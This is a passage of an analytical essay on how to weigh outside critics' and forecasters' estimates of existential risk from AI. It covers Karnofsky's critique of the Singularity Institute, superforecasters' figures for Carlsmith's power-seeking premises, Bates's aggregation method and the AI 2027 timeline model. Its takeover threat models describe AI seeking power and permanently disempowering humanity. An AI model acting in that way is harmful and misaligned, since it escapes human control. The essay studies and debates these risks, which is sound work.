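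Forecasters who change their estimates should examine why. If the superforecasters had good reasons for their old view, new evidence was as likely to lower their estimates as to raise them, and one rise in nine months could be chance. If their estimates keep moving towards the experts' in every survey, they should ask themselves why they don't adopt the experts' estimates at once. The same would apply to insiders if their estimates of catastrophe fell year after year.

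A shared view of how powerful AI will become does not settle how dangerous it is. In the survey that closed in June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

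| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To get one figure from the last column, someone has to say how likely rapid progress is. If he gives it 25% and ignores everything between the two scenarios, he gets

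0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

At 50% he would get 6%. The calculation is rough because it treats the medians of a large group as one person's opinions, but it suggests that speed matters more to these experts than the near-term questions mattered to the pairs in the 2023 study. But the rapid scenario is extreme. Some people who wouldn't be concerned by a better benchmark score would be concerned if machines could do every job by 2030.

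In the rapid scenario, the median expert estimated a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. The experts who attributed less of it to AI thought that pandemics and wars could kill as many people without AI.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70%, higher than the experts' 62%, while the public gave 35%. So although the superforecasters doubted in 2022 that AI would kill nearly everyone, they don't simply expect everything to turn out fine.

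The estimates of 3% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and somewhere between 2% and 10% in 2026 come from different groups and concern different outcomes, so they don't show that experts' estimates rose and then fell. The 3% came from AI specialists who had entered a tournament, and it was for near-total extinction. The 20% came from 11 people whom the organisers had picked because they were worried, and it also covered a permanent collapse. The panel's figures come from a much broader group and are for the death of a tenth of humanity, which is far more likely than extinction. Anyone who tells the safety researcher what "the experts" think should say which experts and which outcome they mean.

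### Forecasters who disagree with forecasters

Some other forecasters with good records are more worried about AI than the superforecasters are. One commenter on the tournament looked at the forecasters whom Alexander had singled out for doing well in his annual contests. They included Samotsvety, which Sempere belongs to, and Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Both gave higher estimates of the risk from AI than the average superforecaster did. Sempere's own estimate is 10%, more than twenty times the median for the tournament's superforecasters, although he wrote an essay about why he was sceptical.

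In summer 2022, while the tournament was under way, the Metaculus forecast for the risk of an AI catastrophe was 6%. The superforecasters gave about 2% on a similar question. A year later the Metaculus forecast had risen to 15%. The institute contacted a few of the tournament's forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most of them kept their original estimates.

The commenter warned against giving this much weight. He had only three or four examples, he had noticed them partly because he was worried himself, and forecasters who belong to the same community may share its opinions. Alexander suspected that Metaculus's figures were higher because people who worry about existential risk like to use it. The questions may also differ in ways that matter, as the tournament's own figures for catastrophe and extinction show.

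Even within the tournament, where everyone answered the same question, estimates of extinction from AI ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Someone who trusts good forecasters therefore still has to choose which ones. He will probably get a figure below 1% from superforecasters, and he will get a higher one from the winners of Alexander's contests. He can't use their scores to tell which group is right about extinction, because they earned those scores on other questions.

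## What informed outside critics have contributed

A bystander can't use forecasting scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust, but some outsiders have offered insiders more than an estimate. They read the insiders' work closely and published explanations of where they thought it went wrong. Insiders usually answered and sometimes admitted mistakes.

### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

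Holden Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, and donors kept asking him about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). He was outside the institute's circle, but he wrote on GiveWell's blog (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them. He did not, however, think the institute was a good use of donors' money.

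The next year he interviewed the institute's staff (notes in Karnofsky, 2011) and debated at length with one of its supporters, Jaan Tallinn (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). He also read most of the Sequences. For a long time he thought his doubts might come from not understanding the subject, but he changed his mind after many more conversations because nobody had answered them clearly. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) restated the institute's argument in six steps and made three main objections.

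Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute builds a vastly intelligent machine, has a proof that the machine's goals are friendly, and has had the proof checked by a hundred of the world's ablest people. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched the machine on, which made him more pessimistic on this point than the insiders. He thought the proof might use a wrong definition of safety, as often happens in cryptography, or the machine might have a false picture of the world that caused trouble only after it had changed its surroundings. He also thought that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

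Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a *tool*. A tool works out the best action and shows it to the user, who can ignore it, as Google Maps does with routes. An *agent* does the same calculation and then carries out the action itself. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the instruction to act. He argued that very capable AI would probably work as a tool by default, since nearly all software did, and that a tool could help people design a safe agent.

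Insiders had told him that a machine would need to be an agent to improve itself or gather data, and that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that a tool could recommend which data to collect, and that an improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. He also argued that anyone reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would be very unlikely to use the institute's safety theory.

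His remaining objection was that the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to general intelligence. If specialised programs improved steadily instead, they might change the world so much that any theory written beforehand would be useless. He compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant.

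Karnofsky also criticised the organisation for claiming special insight into rational thinking with few achievements to show for it, and for losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, out of a budget of $541,080.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He said that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put the point about tools in the second group. In a comment on the published post, he added that the institute was already making comprehensive changes. He gave a longer answer in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, and Yudkowsky published one too. The institute therefore accepted much of Karnofsky's criticism of its management and writing, but did not concede that its view of AI was wrong.

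Both sides of the argument about tools were partly right. Today's language models can answer a question without acting on it, as Karnofsky expected. But companies also sell them as agents because customers want them to do the work rather than describe it, which is close to what insiders had told him would happen.

The conversation went on for years, and both sides were slow to understand each other. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky was still asking the institute's leaders who was doing what. At the start of *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Muehlhauser said that his last guess at Karnofsky's views on the subject had apparently been wrong.

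By 2016 Karnofsky had become much more worried about AI, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation he helped to lead, was making it a priority. In describing how his views had changed, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most MIRI supporters he met had argued that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. For some time he thought this was the main disagreement, although he had noted in 2012 that MIRI's most prominent people rejected the argument. The supporters a critic happens to meet can give him a distorted picture, even if he reads nearly everything.

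An insider who adopted Karnofsky's 90% figure in 2012 would have had to drop it when Karnofsky changed his mind. His point about testing did not depend on his later beliefs, so an insider could still use it.

### Where the superforecasters part from Carlsmith

Karnofsky complained that the institute's arguments were too vague to refute. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split his argument into six premises that critics could challenge individually, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. His employer, Open Philanthropy, later signed a $231,000 contract for superforecasters to estimate the same probabilities. Twenty-one of them reviewed the report, first working alone and then discussing their forecasts on a shared platform, before a final round in May 2023.

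These are the premises in short form, with the medians from Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The last two columns multiply the probabilities as they go:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, all so far | Superforecasters, all so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
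| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| That would be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

After three premises, the superforecasters' combined probability is twice Carlsmith's. They expect the technology to arrive, companies to want it, and making it safe to be hard. After four, the two probabilities are close. Most of the gap comes from the fifth premise, where Carlsmith's figure is eight times theirs. If the superforecasters used his figures for the last two premises and kept their own for the rest, they would reach 4%, almost the same as his 5%.

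The safety researcher and the economist disagree at the same step, over whether people would stop a dangerous system. The superforecasters already accept that AI is improving fast and is hard to make safe, so insiders who offer them more evidence of either don't address the disagreement.

The sixth premise, that permanently losing control to machines would be a catastrophe, differs from the others because it depends partly on what is worth caring about, as well as on what the machines would do. Carlsmith said this made him less inclined to defer to forecasters on it, which seems fair. Leaving it out reduces the gap from a factor of about 25 to about 10.

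When the superforecasters estimated the whole risk directly, their median was 1%, but multiplying their median estimates for the individual premises gives 0.2%. The two figures may differ because a product of medians need not equal the median of each person's product, and because people who estimate one step at a time may forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Asked separately, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. So "the superforecasters' estimate" could mean 0.2%, 1% or 6%, depending on the question.

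Carlsmith moved only a little towards the forecasters' lower figures, because he had read their written arguments and found few persuasive, was unsure how much to trust forecasters on questions so far ahead, and had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He admitted that the lower figures had to make him less confident if higher ones would have made him more confident.

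That does not oblige him to move far. Suppose he expected, with 80% confidence, that their figure would be lower than his, and that a higher one would have raised him from 5% to 9%. Then a lower one should bring him down to 4%, since

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%

This is a good reason for a small change if he really did expect the result. He acknowledged that he had not written down a forecast of it beforehand. By then he had also raised his own estimate to about 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the premises, so readers could not tell which premise he had changed his mind about.

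### The philosophers' reviews

Open Philanthropy had earlier collected reviews from philosophers, safety researchers and others. Their risk estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The highest came from an insider, Nate Soares of MIRI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure much too low.

David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave 2% and looks like a sceptic beside Carlsmith. But he thought there was only a 10% chance that anyone could build such systems by 2070. If they can, his other answers imply a risk of

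0.80 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.75 = 17%

Carlsmith's answers imply 8% on the same assumption. Someone who thinks the technology is coming soon should therefore find Wallace's review more alarming than Carlsmith's report, which isn't apparent from Wallace's 2% estimate.

The one in five million estimate came from David Thorstad, a philosopher now at Vanderbilt University. He gave 0.1% for the third premise and 0.5% for the fifth. On their own, these numbers would lead readers who trust Thorstad to stop worrying and others to ignore him, without helping either group understand AI better.

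But Thorstad also said in his review that he wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he later published his reasons. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for AI takeover needs a strong version of that thesis and that none of its leading defences establishes one. The strength matters because power might be useful to almost any AI system without being worth the effort and risk of seizing it. As the philosopher Dmitri Gallow pointed out in 2023, a billion dollars would help most people do what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because trying takes a great deal of effort and usually fails.

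An insider can check this regardless of who Thorstad is. She can look for a defence of the strong version that he missed, or explain why seizing power would take a very capable machine little effort. If she can do neither, she should become less sure of the step. If she then halved Carlsmith's figure for the third premise, from 40% to 20%, the total would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%, which is a serious change but still far above one in five million. Thorstad's argument supports much less than his number, because showing that nobody has established a claim does not show that its chance is one in a thousand.

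Insiders may adopt a critic's argument without moving towards the critic's estimate, and perhaps without noticing where the argument came from. When Carlsmith wrote about power-seeking again, a commenter pointed out that Gallow, Thorstad and others had already made versions of his argument, some of them in criticisms of his earlier report, and that he had cited none of them.

### Bates's 1.6%

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, had once followed the subject but described his knowledge as about a decade out of date in places. For a contest announced in 2022 by the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency company FTX, he adapted Carlsmith's list of premises to the fund's question. He asked people in the AI risk community to fill in the probabilities and did not give his own opinion of any premise. Forty-two people replied, 14 of whom considered themselves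 at least marginally expert. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk at 1.6%, although the same people's direct estimates averaged 23.2%.

Bates borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to explain why people see no sign of aliens. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each premise, multiplies the answers together and stores the result. Bates ran this 5,000 times.

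A version with two premises and two respondents is small enough to do by hand. Suppose one respondent answers 80% to both questions and the other answers 10% to both. There are four equally likely draws:

| Answer picked for one premise | Answer picked for the other | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 80% | 10% | 8% |
| 10% | 80% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |

Three of the four results are 8% or lower, although the average answer to each question was 45%. A single low answer makes the product low, and high answers can't offset it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. In Bates's runs, about half the results were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or higher. He concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

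He combined the 5,000 into one figure by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging log-odds. In the small example, this gives 9.7%, while the arithmetic mean, which adds the four results and divides by four, gives 20.25%.

### Which mean to use

In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a commenter named Ross, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in judging, objected that a bettor should use the arithmetic mean, which he said was 9.65% on Bates's results. Ross at first thought Bates had taken the geometric mean of the probabilities, which can make the chances of heads and tails add up to less than 100%. Bates explained that he had averaged odds, which avoids the problem, and reworded his essay to make this clear.

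Ross had a better objection. Suppose you are equally likely to be in a world where your chance of winning a bet is 1% and one where it is 49%. The bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Over a hundred such bets you should win about 25, so you gain $5 per bet on average. But the geometric mean of the odds gives a 9% chance of winning. At 9% you would expect to lose $11 per bet, so you would turn down a bet that is profitable on average.

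He also described drawing a ball from a series of urns, with a 10% chance overall that the ball is dangerous. One could describe the same 10% in several ways:

| Possible worlds | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Half have a 9.9% risk and half 10.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Half have a 19% risk and half 1% | 10% | 4.6% |
| A tenth have a 99.1% risk and the rest 0.1% | 10% | 0.3% |

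The person drawing the ball is in the same danger each time. The geometric mean falls only because someone has divided the danger up differently, so it can't be the probability of disaster.

Bates replied that no single figure could represent the whole range of results, and that he was not especially attached to his choice of mean. His point holds for planning, because a funder that can cheaply find out whether it is in the 1% world or the 49% world should do so before spending much on either. But Ross is right about the probability. Bates described his results as worlds we might live in, so the overall chance of an event is the arithmetic mean of its chances in those worlds, weighted by how likely each world is.

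Averaging log-odds can be sensible when several people read the same evidence with random error. But most of Bates's 5,000 results combine answers from different respondents, so they don't represent any one person's opinion. Mixing answers this way also removes any tendency for the same people to give high estimates on every question. In the small example, the respondents' own overall estimates are 64% and 1%, with an arithmetic mean of 32.5%. Mixing their answers lowered the arithmetic mean to 20.25%, even without using a geometric mean. Bates warned that his method was "incredibly brittle" to connections of this kind.

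Random picking does not otherwise lower the arithmetic mean. If the answers are independent, the average product equals the product of the averages, as in 45% × 45% = 20.25%. The averages in Bates's survey multiply to 18.7%, so his runs should have averaged about that. It isn't clear why Ross had 9.65%, or why Bates's text suggests about 15%, but the essay and its spreadsheet went through several versions, which may explain the discrepancies. If the runs did average about 18.7%, the choice of mean accounts for the whole drop from 18.7% to 1.6%. If they averaged 9.65%, it accounts for a little under half of that drop.

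As Bates said himself, the 1.6% figure concerns what rationalists interested in AI believe, so it doesn't belong on a list of sceptical outside estimates. If his respondents all learned the same mistake from the same essays, his figure contains it too. His contribution as an outsider was a claim about statistics. If it had been correct, insiders would have had to accept it by their own standards, even if they thought he knew nothing about AI.

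Open Philanthropy took over the contest after FTX collapsed, and the essay won one of its $25,000 third prizes. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, says that the judges did not endorse every argument and sometimes liked a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. The prize may suggest that insiders found the essay worth answering, but it doesn't show that they came to believe the 1.6% figure.

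### titotal and AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, is a story in which AI overtakes people within a few years. It came with a model of when AI would become a superhuman programmer. The team was part of the AI risk community: Kokotajlo and Lifland had reviewed Carlsmith's report, with Kokotajlo putting the risk at 65% and Lifland at 30%.

The critic who went through the model's code writes on effective altruist forums as titotal. He is an outsider more because of his opinions than because of the company he keeps, and he corresponded with the team before publishing. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), titotal objected that the model's growth curves lacked a sound justification and that its forecasts barely depended on how capable AI systems were at the start.

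A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the length of task that AI can manage doubles in T months, and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Then n doublings take

T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

However many doublings are needed, this never exceeds 10T. If T is five months, AI will manage tasks of any length within 50 months. Here is how long it takes to reach tasks that occupy a person for a month, or 160 working hours:

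| Length of task AI can manage now | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes five months | If each is 10% quicker than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.3 | 47 months | 31 months |
| 1 second | 19.1 | 96 months | 43 months |

Starting with AI that is 900 times less capable delays the result by about four years if growth is steady, but by only one year if it accelerates. Assuming acceleration therefore determines much of the answer before the modeller looks at any AI system. That would be acceptable if there were strong evidence for acceleration, but titotal thought there was too little.

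Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out, agreed with some of it and promised changes to the write-up. He had also updated the model that month. Titotal said the new version met some of his objections, but most still applied. Lifland still disagreed about method. The team thought its model was the least bad one available and that publishing it let others see and criticise the reasoning, as titotal had done. Titotal wanted a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a good fit with existing data before anyone used it to make decisions. The team published a successor in December 2025.

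In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, another insider thanked titotal for the substance of his critique but objected to his calling the model "bad". *The practical value of flawed models*, by someone who works on AI governance, objected that preparing too late could be worse than preparing too early, and that there may be no plan that works however fast AI develops. That may be a good reason to act early, but it doesn't fix the model's flaws.

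titotal also noticed that the first report on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had described one of its questions wrongly, and the institute corrected it. Nobody had to decide how good a judge of AI he was. They only had to compare the description with the question.

Finding a mistake in a forecast does not prove the opposite forecast. Suppose a reader gave a 20% chance of superhuman programmers by 2028, then raised it to 40% because of the model in *AI 2027*. If titotal persuades the reader that the model adds no evidence, the reader should return to about 20%. Dropping to 2% would require evidence that progress will be slow.

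### Weighing an argument and weighing a number

A checkable argument or a found error deserves the same response whoever offers it, because an insider can test it herself. She can verify that the sum of the shrinking doubling times has a limit of 10T without trusting titotal, even if titotal has never studied mathematics. She doesn't need to trust Ross about the bet, either.

A reader can't test a probability given without an argument. When Thorstad gives one in five million, she can only ask how good his judgment is on this subject, whether he knows the insiders' case, and whether his mistakes differ from theirs. The same applies to Soares's 77%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly ask governments to explain their reasoning, which they say matters most when a policy is burdensome and the burden falls more on some people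 than others.

Carlsmith noticed that two people may know all the same considerations but weigh them differently, and that good forecasters may be better at this weighing. If so, their written reasons will look unimpressive even when their estimates are good, and someone who counts only arguments will miss what they know. The superforecasters' 5% estimate for disempowerment therefore deserves some weight, even though their reviews were unpersuasive. It deserves less than their forecast of an election would, because this sort of judgment usually comes from practice with quick feedback, which nobody has had with AI takeover.

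The distinction also depends on who is reading. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, disputes what these theorems establish. An insider with the right training can go through his argument line by line. Most bystanders can't, so they have to trust either Thorstad or the insiders who answer him, much as they would if they were given only a number.

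A bystander in this position can take different parts of the question to different experts. Any competent mathematician can check whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, even one who has never thought about AI risk. Engineers can judge whether the assumptions describe the systems companies build, also without needing an opinion about extinction. The bystander can also ask the critic for an example, such as a simple system that satisfies the theorem and does not seek power in any worrying sense, since an example is often easier to follow than the argument it comes from.

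If none of that is possible, a bystander can watch how the insiders respond. They have reasons to resist criticism of their own work, so a concession from them is stronger evidence than a rejection. Suppose they would concede 30% of the time if the criticism were right and 2% of the time if it were wrong. A bystander who starts at 50% should go to 94% if they concede, but only down to 42% if they don't. These numbers are invented, and insiders who wanted to look open-minded might concede small points too readily. Still, Muehlhauser's admission that the institute had not clearly answered Karnofsky was better evidence than more criticism from Karnofsky would have been.

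Karnofsky's own change of mind should be weighed the same way. He had publicly criticised the institute at length and had good reason to defend what he wrote, so his growing worry is stronger evidence for the insiders' case than a new recruit's enthusiasm would be. But he had spent years talking to the insiders by then, which weakens that evidence.
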